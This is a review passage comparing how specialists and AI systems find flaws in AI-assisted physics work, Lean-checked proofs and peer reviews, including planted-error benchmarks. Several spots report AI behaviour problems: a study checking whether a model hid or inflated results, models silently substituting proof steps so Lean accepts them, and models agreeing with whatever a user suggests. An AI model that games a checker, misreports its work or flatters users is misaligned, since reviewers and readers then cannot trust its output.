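Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign in the logs that Claude Opus 4.8 had hidden or misrepresented its results, yet all 15 of the model's papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity gate. The two studies used different tasks and different standards. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception that made a result seem stronger, while a paper can fail the integrity gate because of a single careless mismatch with its code.

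## Physics arguments and formal proofs checked by specialists

Comparing the papers in *Into the Unknown* with their logs exposed many of the papers' faults. A theoretical argument has no logs, so a checker has to follow the reasoning and decide whether it answers the question. Even software that runs without errors can be based on a wrong assumption about the data.

### A void finder that mishandled survey edges

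In February 2026, astrophysicist Paul Sutter presented collaborators with a new version of the software he develops to find cosmic voids, the large and nearly empty regions between galaxies. He had developed the code partly in long sessions with an AI model. The new version ran ten times as fast as the old one and could handle surveys a hundred times as large.

*A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a talk by Sutter in which, after about ten minutes, a collaborator said that something seemed off. Tangermann quotes Sutter's account of the error from the magazine *Nautilus*: "It was subtle, but it was very wrong." The software had mishandled the edges of surveys, so everything that depended on that step was wrong too.

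Survey edges are a familiar problem in this work. A survey records galaxies in only part of the sky, so the space beyond its edge looks empty in the data even if it is full of galaxies. Software that ignores this may report false voids or misjudge the size of real ones. Tangermann does not specify the mistake or how the collaborator recognised it, but recognising it probably took experience with real surveys. He also mentions no automated check of the code. Testing the code on a simulated survey with known voids might have caught the error if the simulation had realistic edges.

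### A proof about jamming

Jamming is what physicists call the process in which tightly packed grains lock into a rigid but disordered pile. In 2014 Giorgio Parisi, Francesco Zamponi and three colleagues published a theory of jamming for spheres in infinitely many dimensions, where the mathematics is simpler. Two of the theory's exponents, which describe how quantities change close to the jamming point, were a = 0.29213 and b = 0.70787. They seemed to add up to exactly 1, but nobody could prove it.

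In *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, Parisi and Zamponi (2026) present a proof that they say Claude Opus 4.7 derived essentially by itself. They first had the model solve the equations numerically, and asked for a proof only at the end of a 40-prompt conversation.

The proof uses two functions from the theory. One, p, comes from a probability and is always positive. The other, f, goes from 1 at one end of its range to 0 at the other. Claude multiplied the equation for p by f(1 − f) and integrated. Most of the terms cancel, leaving:

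c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K

Here c is a third exponent, and D, N and K are integrals involving p and f. The 2014 theory had already established that D = 2N, which means that a jammed packing is on the edge of instability. The left side is therefore zero, so either a + b = 1 or K = 0.

According to Parisi and Zamponi, the only tricky step is ruling out K = 0. K is the integral of p × f(1 − f), so it is positive if f stays between 0 and 1. But the equation for f also has solutions in which f becomes negative, and the equation alone does not determine which solution describes a real packing. The proof resolves this by using the fuller theory from which the equation was derived. A checker who did not know about the other solutions might not see that this step was needed.

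It is less clear what the physicists had to correct. Lee (2026), in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*, writes that the first proof reportedly had many errors. According to a press statement Lee quotes, it needed several rounds of verification and revision. Parisi and Zamponi mention only "some inconsistencies" in an early version, which they pointed out and the model corrected. They do not list these inconsistencies, but they have published the full conversations. They also edited the model's draft and removed some obscure passages that the proof did not need.

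In both accounts, specialists found faults in an argument whose central idea was sound. Parisi and Zamponi were unusually well placed to find them because they had helped create the theory. That expertise may also have kept them from finding the proof themselves, since they had been looking for a deep relationship between the two functions and never tried this simpler approach.

### A criterion for nonlinear quantum mechanics

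In standard quantum mechanics, the operator that governs how a system's state changes, called the Hamiltonian, does not depend on that state. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg explored theories in which it does. Physicists call these theories nonlinear and have long asked whether they are compatible with relativity.

*Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025), published in *Physics Letters B*, proposed a criterion for answering this question. Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, says in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that GPT-5 suggested the main idea while he was testing its understanding of one of his older papers.

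The approach divides spacetime into slices, each representing all of space at one moment, and follows the state from slice to slice. Relativity allows many ways of slicing, and they must all lead to the same result. Take two points, x and y, that are too far apart for light to pass between them. Pushing the slice forward at x and then at y must have the same effect as doing it in the opposite order. For a nonlinear theory, this requires:

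[H(x), N(y)] + [N(x), H(y)] + [N(x), N(y)] + iħ(δ<sub>y</sub>N(x) − δ<sub>x</sub>N(y)) = 0

H is the ordinary Hamiltonian at a point and N is the state-dependent addition. The bracket [A, B] means AB − BA, which is zero when the order of A and B doesn't matter. δ<sub>y</sub>N(x) is the change in N at x caused by pushing the slice forward at y, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.

Hsu applied the criterion to three theories. Two failed, including one that David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran had designed to prevent influences from travelling faster than light. Weinberg's theory would pass if operations at distant points still commuted, meaning that their order made no difference. Hsu argued that nonlinear evolution would eventually destroy this property, so Weinberg's theory would fail too.

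#### Oppenheim's objection

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, argued that the criterion tests for something else. A Hamiltonian is local if it is built up from separate points and nonlocal if it ties distant points together directly. Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, compared each of Hsu's three theories with a linear counterpart:

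| How the Hamiltonian uses points in spacetime | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| Each point separately | Passes | Passes |
| Pairs of points across space | Fails | Fails |
| Each point with earlier points that could influence it | Fails | Fails |

The test's result depends on whether the Hamiltonian is local, and making the Hamiltonian nonlinear doesn't change the result. This is a serious problem because Weinberg's nonlinear theory passes the test, even though Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown about 35 years earlier that theories like it allow signals to travel faster than light.

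Their argument relies on entanglement. Suppose Alice and Bob hold two particles whose spins are always opposite, but neither spin has a definite direction yet. Bob's average spin along the vertical axis is 0, so any term in his Hamiltonian proportional to that average is also 0. When Alice measures her particle and finds its spin pointing up, Bob's must point down, so his average becomes −1 and the term becomes nonzero, however far away he is. Hsu's criterion compares operations at x and y but does not include a measurement on an entangled state, so it can't detect this effect.

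Other specialists agreed with much of the objection. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, rejected Hsu's argument that operations at distant points would stop commuting. Diósi points out that for any given state, the evolution is an ordinary quantum transformation, which preserves commutation, so Weinberg's theory meets the condition. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) likewise treats the claim that nonlinear theories typically fail the condition as rebutted, because locality is what matters.

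Oppenheim and Diósi do not fully agree on the flaw. Oppenheim says that Weinberg's theory violates the symmetry of relativity. Diósi agrees that measurements on entangled particles would allow faster-than-light signals, but says the equation still gives the same result for every slicing of spacetime. If an evaluator used one specialist's description of the flaw as the answer key, it might mark the other's description wrong.

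#### Hsu's reply

In a comment on Oppenheim's blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Hsu pointed out that Kaplan and Rajendran believe their theory escapes the Gisin–Polchinski argument, but that it fails Hsu's criterion. The criterion might therefore be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. Hsu also argued that the question deserved a closer look using quantum field theory, since physicists still propose nonlinear theories.

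This is a reasonable defence of the criterion's usefulness, but it does not explain why linear nonlocal theories fail too. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri accepts Oppenheim's point but thinks the criterion could still help rule out theories whose nonlocality is hard to see.

Kajuri also raised a different objection. In the late 1990s, Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that when spacetime has more than two dimensions, a quantum field generally cannot be moved between arbitrary slices in the way the method requires. GPT-5 had not connected this result with the problem. Hsu replied that the result concerns large moves between distant slices, whereas his criterion needs only small local ones. Varadarajan disagreed, saying that even the small moves are ill-defined. Hsu then suggested that the criterion might survive in an approximate version of the theory that ignores the finest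 details, which Kajuri thought plausible.

#### Who missed the error

This case comes close to a same-output test. Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none of them found the error until he prompted them explicitly. GPT-5.1 did notice that the paper contributed nothing new. The test was informal. It used one paper and came with no details of the prompts or the number of attempts, and newer models might do better. The models' later agreement with Oppenheim is weak evidence that they understood the flaw, because models often agree with whatever a user suggests.

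Earlier checks had also missed the error. Hsu had used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max to look for errors, with separate copies proposing and checking steps, and the journal's reviewers had accepted the paper. At first, Oppenheim missed it too. His original post said he had no reason to think the paper was wrong, only unnecessary, and he added the stronger objection after a closer look. To find the error, he had to notice that the criterion gave the wrong result for a theory that Gisin and Polchinski's work had already ruled out. Knowing that work was not enough, since Hsu's paper cites it.

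### What a proof checker guarantees

Oppenheim accepted that the mathematics behind the criterion was technically correct but objected that it addressed a different question. The same problem can occur with proof checkers such as Lean, because a formal statement can follow from the axioms and definitions in the file without being the theorem its author describes in words.

Suppose someone announces a checked proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The file contains this definition:

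*A number p is prime if it is greater than 1 and every number that divides it is either 1 or at most p.*

The last words should be "or p itself". No divisor of a positive number is larger than the number, so this definition makes every number above 1 prime. The theorem then has a one-line proof, because any even number n greater than 2 equals 2 + (n − 2). For example, 100 is 2 + 98, and 98 is prime under this definition. Lean would correctly accept this proof because the formal statement is true, but that statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

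To find the mistake, a reader needs to check only the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, however long the proof is. Testing a definition on familiar cases also helps. With the faulty definition here, Lean could prove that 4 is prime, which anyone who remembers school mathematics would know is wrong. For a definition from current research, it may take a specialist to know which cases should fail. Authors can reduce the risk by using definitions from Lean's shared library, which many mathematicians have tested in their own work.

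### When the written proof differs from the checked one

A formal statement can match the announced theorem even though the checked proof differs from the one in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines this second kind of mismatch. Its sample is small, with two simple exercises and two discrepancies in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI proved that solutions of these equations can blow up, meaning that they stop being smooth, after a finite time. It released a paper in ordinary mathematical language, along with Lean code described as formalising the paper's results.

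In one exercise, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement with a wrong proof and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The wrong proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the original expression equals 1. The model used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted its proof. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the original proof would have been misled. In the other exercise, the original proof was correct, but the model replaced it with a different correct proof.

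The Navier–Stokes discrepancies are more technical:

| Step | Written proof | Closest Lean result |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding a function and its first m derivatives in terms of another function | Uses up to m + 4 derivatives of the other function | Uses up to m + 5 derivatives |
| Bounding the effect of pressure, in a proof that two solutions are identical | Uses a measure of how much the two velocities differ | Also uses a measure of how sharply that difference varies in space |

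In the first step, the Lean result is weaker because it requires more information to reach the same conclusion. In the second step, the two bounds are hard to compare, and the arguments behind them differ substantially.

Such differences can arise because the usual procedure rewards only a proof that Lean accepts. The model writes a version, Lean checks it, and the model revises it until it passes. If a written step is wrong or hard to formalise, the model can replace it and still succeed.

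Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows OpenAI's theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof contains an error. The written argument for the first bound also looks sound where the two versions differ. It relies on the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all points k of a two-dimensional grid being finite, which it is. The mismatch matters mainly to mathematicians who want to reuse an intermediate result from the paper, since Lean may have checked only a weaker version.

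The researchers say that comparing the two proofs by hand is delicate and very time-consuming. The comparison requires someone who can read Lean and knows this kind of mathematics well enough to see whether an extra derivative changes the result. GPT-6 Astra also identified both discrepancies, in just over three minutes each, but it was told in the prompts which passage to examine and that the researchers suspected a mismatch. The researchers do not report how often it finds such differences without a hint, or how often it reports differences that don't exist.

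Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, so none could faithfully translate every mathematical text either. This limit concerns the hardest cases and is little evidence of how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. The researchers expect to find substantial mismatches in OpenAI's related proof about the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids, but their examination so far is only preliminary.

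## Human and AI reviewers searching the same papers for flaws

Few of the cases so far had specialists and AI reviewers look for flaws in the same text. Studies of peer review allow this comparison because a journal's reviewers and an AI reviewer can read the same manuscript. People wrote most of the papers in these studies, so the results measure how well each group finds mistakes in human-written papers, which may differ from those in AI-written ones.

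### How experts rated the reviews

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. For each paper, the journal had published the peer reviews and its authors had posted the manuscript as it stood before review, so AI reviewers could read the same version as the human reviewers.

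The AI reviewers were agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They could open the supplementary files and source code, run programs and search the web, except for the publisher's sites. Each wrote up to five criticisms per paper and supported them with quotations.

The team split every review into single criticisms, 2,960 in all. Then 45 scientists, matched to the papers by subfield, spent 469 hours rating them in three steps:

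- correctness: the problem exists in the paper, and the reviewer states it clearly;
- significance: for a correct criticism, fixing the problem would improve the paper a lot (2), a little (1) or not enough to be worth mentioning (0);
- evidence: for a correct criticism worth at least 1, the reviewer gives enough support for it.

Human and AI reviewers could raise very different criticisms of the same paper. For a chemistry paper that proposed a faster way to simulate how molecules move, a human reviewer asked for a comparison with Car–Parrinello molecular dynamics, a common alternative. An AI reviewer read the source code and objected that it solved a central equation without any safeguard for nearly identical inputs, which can make the calculation fail.

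### Less often correct, but more often important

The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer for each paper. The table gives average results per paper. The last column is the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
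| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often important. GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher than the top-rated human on the combined measure (p = 0.009), while the other two did not differ significantly from the top-rated human. The comparison was demanding because the top-rated human was usually the best of two or three people.

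The limit of five criticisms may have raised the AI reviewers' averages, although Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap. A reviewer limited to five criticisms will leave out minor points, while the human reviewers made about nine each and often included small requests. In total, the top-rated humans received 544 ratings that were good on all three criteria, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. An author would have received about twice as many useful criticisms from the best human as from GPT-5.2, mixed with more unimportant ones.

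The scientists' overall opinions of GPT-5.2's reviews and the top-rated human's were also closer than the combined measure suggests. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good in 48.6% of cases and preferred the human's in the rest. They could tell which reviews came from AI, which may have influenced them in either direction. The papers appeared between 2020 and 2025, so the models may also have seen some of the published papers or reviews in training.

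Other studies have compared whole reviews, with mixed results. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors and an AI judge both preferred the AI reviews in most cases. The editors' preference is stronger evidence, since AI judges sometimes favour model-like writing. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. King and Worthington report that two editors who did not know who had written the reviews rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria. But they also cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers made more detailed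 and varied points than ChatGPT.

Kim's study is more useful here than these comparisons because scientists rated whether each criticism was correct.

### How often the experts agreed

A second scientist independently rated the criticisms of 27 papers. The table shows how often the two scientists agreed. Kappa and AC1 are the corrections for chance described earlier.

| Question | Criticisms | Same rating | Kappa | AC1 |
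|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kim and colleagues rely mainly on AC1, but the low kappa for correctness matters more here because it reflects disagreement over which criticisms were wrong. If both experts rejected criticisms as incorrect at the same rate, the published figures imply that each rejected about 11% of the 908. At least one expert would then have rejected about 165 criticisms, but both would have rejected the same one in only about 36 cases (4%).

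This makes the experts' verdicts on individual criticisms unreliable, but averages over hundreds of criticisms are steadier. GPT-5.2 led mostly because the experts rated its criticisms as more significant, and significance was where their ratings differed most often, so a different panel might have given the AI reviewers a larger or smaller advantage.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether AI judges could replace the experts. On correctness, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts' ratings 87.9% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. However, a judge that called every criticism correct would have agreed with an expert about 89% of the time. Kim and colleagues say the AI judges' faults included being too lenient towards technically detailed criticisms.

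### Overlap between reviewers

Two reviewers may criticise the same part of a paper for different reasons. One might complain that a chart lacks error bars, for example, while the other dislikes its colours. Kim and colleagues compared each criticism with every criticism of the same paper by other reviewers, and counted two as a match only when they made the same objection to the same part of the paper.

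About 3% of the pairs of points from two human reviewers matched, compared with 5% for a human and an AI reviewer and 21% for two AI reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore adds fewer new points than a second person does.

Part of this difference comes from the length of the reviews, since AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and human reviews about nine. Two identical reviews with four distinct criticisms each would match in 4 of 16 pairs of criticisms, or 25%. With nine criticisms each, they would match in 9 of 81 pairs, or 11%. The AI reviews were therefore close to repeating one another, while human reviews overlapped more than the 3% figure suggests.

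The human figure is also hard to measure. GPT-5.4 compared the 65,704 pairs, and the team corrected the result for its mistakes:

true share of matches = (share labelled as matches − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

On 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 detected 87.1% of the matches and wrongly reported a match for 3.2% of the other pairs. The corrected figure of 3.4% for human reviewers implies that GPT-5.4 labelled about 6% of their pairs as matches and that about half of those labels were wrong. A small error in the 3.2% false alarm rate would therefore change the figure for human reviewers considerably, and the figure for AI reviewers much less.

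An easier measure to interpret is the share of one human reviewer's criticisms that somebody else also made:

| Compared with | Same part of the paper | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

One AI reviewer raised about as many of a human reviewer's criticisms as another human reviewer did. Three AI reviewers together missed more than half of the human criticisms, and about 41% of those that experts had rated good on all three criteria.

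Some 26% of the AI criticisms had no match in any human review. Experts rated 82% of these correct, nearly the same as for the other AI criticisms (84%), although fewer were highly significant.

The small overlap between human reviewers' criticisms suggests that a typical paper has many more possible criticisms than any one review contains. If two reviewers each drew nine criticisms at random from a common pool and shared 26% of them, the pool would contain about 34. The real number is probably larger, because reviewers are more likely to share obvious criticisms than obscure ones. The study can't provide a true detection rate for human or AI reviewers, since nobody counted the flaws that every reviewer missed.

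### Recurring weaknesses of AI reviewers

The scientists also wrote comments, 260 of which described a weakness of the AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues sorted these into 16 kinds. The five most common kinds made up almost three-quarters of the 260 comments.

| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the conventions of the subfield | 54 |
| Making harsh, unrealistic or irrelevant demands | 46 |
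| Reporting something as missing when the paper contains it | 37 |
| Repeating the other AI reviewers | 28 |
| Being vague or wordy, with no clear recommendation | 24 |
| Citing evidence that appeared after the manuscript | 9 |
| Ten other kinds | 62 |

GPT-5.2's review of a particle physics paper from the LHCb experiment at CERN illustrates the problem with conventions. GPT-5.2 objected that nobody outside could reproduce the result, because the authors had not published a machine-readable version of their statistical model or the numbers they had set using simulations. The expert agreed that this information was absent but called the criticism irrelevant. CERN's collaborations keep such material internally, and physicists do not expect authors to release everything needed to repeat an analysis.

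A specialist who knows the convention can tell that the omission is normal and not a sign of careless work. But the convention itself may be a poor one, and the specialist may be excusing a real weakness because everyone in the field shares it. Someone from a field that requires open data might side with GPT-5.2. Still, the criticism was little use to these authors, who had followed the usual practice.

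Another criticism, of a paper predicting future air pollution in China, was false. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the paper ignored a known fault in climate models, which underestimate fine particles in heavily polluted regions. The models do have this fault, but the paper included an equation to correct for it. A climate scientist who had not read the methods section would find this coherent but wrong criticism convincing. Kim and colleagues attribute the error to the amount of material, because the agent summarises files that exceed what the model can handle at once and loses details.

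The most common complaints were about how seriously the AI reviewers treated a problem, not whether it existed. In the shadow evaluations described earlier, damaging faults were similarly listed among many minor ones.

Another 132 comments described strengths. Scientists most often praised the checking of statistics and methods (45 comments), then the inspection of source code (28) and technical depth in the subfield (27). When reviewing a paper on simulating electrons with neural networks, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the code and found that readers could not tell which version of a central formula the authors had used. No other reviewer had checked this. The expert was impressed and admitted that they rarely read code because it takes too long.

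Kim and colleagues write that human reviewers do not share the AI reviewers' 16 weaknesses. The comments are weak evidence for this, because the team did not compile a similar list for human reviewers. Human reviewers also overlook passages and make unreasonable demands, and experts judged that about a fifth of the criticisms from the lowest-rated human reviewers were incorrect.

### Errors planted in clinical trials

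In October 2026, a study led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California reported a much larger advantage for AI, after testing 15 models on clinical trial reports containing methodological errors. The Polish news report *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* (Geekweek) says that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and up to 99% in newer papers. The weakest model found 53%, while human reviewers had found 27%. The Russian report *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) gives 94% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 86% for GPT-6 Luna.

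The human result comes from a study published in 2008 and described in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. The researchers took three published reports of randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives which treatment, and removed the authors' names. They added nine major and five minor errors to each report, including a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random.

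The readers were 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*, who did not know the papers contained planted errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 of them read each paper and found an average of 2.6 to 3 major errors. This is 29% to 33% of the major errors, so the figure of 27% may also include the minor ones. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one major error or none.

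The human reviewers probably spent almost two hours on each paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* gives averages of 109 and 117 minutes for the two groups in a trial of reviewer training at the same journal, probably part of the same project. The AI models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes.

Rust's team gave the models the three old papers and a second set of trials published in 2026, which contained the same 14 types of error. The second set reduced the risk that a model had memorised the answers. Opus 5.5 did at least as well on the newer papers, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its result. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, compared every review with a fixed list of the errors, without being told which model had written it. Their scoring might be biased towards a model from the same company, but using a fixed list limits that bias.

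The models and the human reviewers read the same three papers, so this comes close to testing both on the same output. But three papers are a small sample, and the humans were writing ordinary reviews. Some may have noticed an error and thought it too minor to mention, or stopped looking once they had found enough to recommend rejection. Journals also use several reviewers per paper. If each found 27% of the errors independently, three together would find about 61%, but the real figure would probably be lower because reviewers would tend to find the same easy errors.

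The news reports do not say how often the models objected to something that was sound, so the models' precision is unknown.

Whether reviewers find a flaw also depends on the kind of error. Medical researchers have long had written standards for reporting trials. The best known, CONSORT, dates from 1996 and lists what every report of a randomised trial should contain. A model that has learned these standards can check a paper against them without knowing much about the disease or the drug. The crystal symmetry rules made it possible to find bad materials data in the same way.

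### Planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested a wider range of errors and also measured false alarms. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all posted online after the models' training data ended. AI agents planted 357 errors, at three levels of severity, in four categories:

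- citations, such as reversing the conclusion of a cited paper;
- numbers, from a small mismatch between the abstract and the text to percentages that add up to more than 100;
- mathematics, from a wrong sign on a minor term to an equation whose units are impossible;
- general problems, from typing mistakes to a contradiction between the abstract and the results.

They made three faulty copies of each paper, with at most four errors per copy, and kept one clean copy. Twelve AI systems reviewed every copy, except for one system that skipped the machine-learning papers. Some models were tested with two versions of the instructions. The short version was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the long version was 978 lines that included what to check. The table shows the share of errors that each of nine systems detected.

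| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short instructions | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short instructions | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short instructions | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7), long instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% |
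| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Skepthical is the team's own system. It combines several models with programs that check equations and calculations, and it always retrieves and reads the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, could have looked up the same sources but never did, with either long or short instructions. The instructions did affect its other checks, since it wrote and ran 21 programs on the astrophysics papers with the long version and none with the short one.

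The advantage of reading the sources disappeared in machine learning, where several other systems did slightly better than Skepthical on citations. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models already have enough knowledge of that literature to recognise many false citations. Some planted errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, also took only general knowledge of the field to spot.

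#### False alarms on clean copies

The team had AI judges and programs examine each complaint and counted only clearly false ones as false alarms, since a complaint could also identify a real mistake that had not been planted. For most systems, false alarms made up less than 10% of complaints about clean copies. Skepthical's rates were 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning.

AI complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Authors therefore have good reason to check an AI's objection to an equation before changing anything.

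These false-alarm rates may be too low, because ambiguous complaints did not count as false. Skepthical's rate may also be too low because the team used Skepthical's own mathematics program to decide which mathematical complaints were valid, and a complaint that had already passed that program would probably pass again. A person checked the detection results for only one paper and did not check the false alarms.

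The team tested no human reviewers, so the benchmark can't show whether a specialist would have found the errors that the AI systems missed.

### The test with a 27% detection rate

A much less favourable result comes from a set of papers in which Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych planted faulty reasoning. They call the altered versions counterfactual because each shows what the paper would look like if one step in its argument no longer held. For instance, a table might show a method winning two of five comparisons while the altered conclusion claims it won all five.

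*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested seven AI reviewers on 115 of these papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. A reviewer succeeded only if it mentioned the error among the paper's weaknesses.

| Reviewer | Model | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5-397B | 21% |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 19% |
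| ReviewRL | Qwen3-8B | 17% |
| AgentReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 15% |
| DeepReview | Qwen3-8B | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | Qwen3-8B | 2% |

ProReviewer, the team's own system, reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims to verify and questions to answer, which it uses to decide what to read next. It did best with a small model of 8 billion parameters, but its lead over AI-Scientist-v2 is only about seven papers.

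Fang and colleagues found that the missed errors often involved inconsistent numbers or reversed cause and effect. ProReviewer had recorded some of these errors in its log but left them out of the final review. The 27% figure therefore counts only the errors it reported, and somewhat understates how many it detected.

The team also had AI judges score ordinary reviews from the same systems for qualities such as depth and usefulness. CycleReviewer averaged 0.36 out of 1 and ProReviewer 0.57, a much smaller difference than in their detection rates. A system's reviews can therefore look reasonably good even if the system almost never detects faulty reasoning.

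### Why planted errors differ from natural ones

Planted errors can be easier to find than unplanted ones because they often contradict the rest of the paper. If a scientist enters a wrong conversion factor at the start of an analysis, every later table, chart and conclusion will be based on it, so the paper will be consistent. If a tester instead changes one number in a finished paper from 4.2 to 2.4, the abstract may still give 4.2. A careful reader can find that error without knowing the subject, but finding the wrong conversion factor requires outside knowledge or the original data.

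Testers also choose errors with a definite location and a clear right answer so that they can score the results. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and questions of novelty. Such tests omit many weaknesses that specialists care about, such as an unconvincing explanation.

In other ways, planted errors can be harder to catch than natural ones. A reviewer might notice a small mismatch in the second decimal place but not mention it, because it would rarely matter. Testers usually start with competent papers, so the planted error may be the only visible flaw, whereas a naturally bad study often has several related faults, and noticing one leads the reviewer to the others. The altered paper may also have more important genuine weaknesses, and a short review may have room only for those.

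Kim and colleagues provide a rough measure for natural flaws. They used their data to build an automated test that counts how many of the best human criticisms an AI reviewer also makes. Claude Opus 4.7 found 39% and GPT-5.4 found 27%. Allowing GPT-5.4 to make up to 15 criticisms instead of five raised its result to 42%, so the five-criticism limit explains part of its low score. Human reviewers also overlap little, with one person repeating only about 26% of another's criticisms. Low scores on this test therefore mostly reflect how many different things reviewers can reasonably object to rather than reviewers' ability, unlike low scores on a test with a fixed set of planted errors.

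### What could explain both 99% and 27%

Neither figure contradicts the other, because the tests differed in almost every respect:

| | Clinical trials | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Best reviewer | Claude Opus 5.5 | ProReviewer, based on Qwen3-8B |
| Subject | Medicine | AI research |
| Planted errors | 14 standard types of methodological error | A finding, result or conclusion that no longer holds |
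| Detection rate | Up to 99% | 27% |

The choice of models is probably a large part of the explanation. Fang and colleagues tested small models and open-weight ones, not the strongest commercial models. In Zubeldia's test, changing the model raised the detection rate in astrophysics from 12% to 61%, with the same papers and short instructions. Two small models trained specifically on reviewing found almost no flaws, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on.

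The kind of error can affect detection just as much. With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors in astrophysics but only 18% of the citation errors. Methodological errors in a clinical trial break rules that apply to every trial, so a model can check any trial against them. But to find a conclusion that no longer follows from the results, it has to work out what those particular results support.

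The longer instructions also had a large effect, raising Claude Code's detection rate by 32 percentage points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning. A reviewer given a list of things to check has an easier task than one simply asked for a review.

Running Claude Opus 5.5 on the 115 papers with faulty reasoning would separate these explanations. A score near 99% would mean that the low result came from using weaker models, while a score near 27% would mean that such errors remain hard for even the best models. The test would also need clean copies of the papers to show whether the model can tell a broken argument from a sound one. Having specialists in the papers' subfields read the same copies, with the same instructions and enough time, would show which of these errors people find and the model misses.

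## Cases where the model and the specialist disagree

Most of the tests described so far treat the specialist as right. *Into the Unknown*, for example, compared its AI judge with scientists and counted every disagreement against the judge. In a few recent cases, someone checked which side had made the mistake, and sometimes it was the specialist. How quickly people could settle a disagreement depended largely on the subject.

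### Fifty unpublished physics problems

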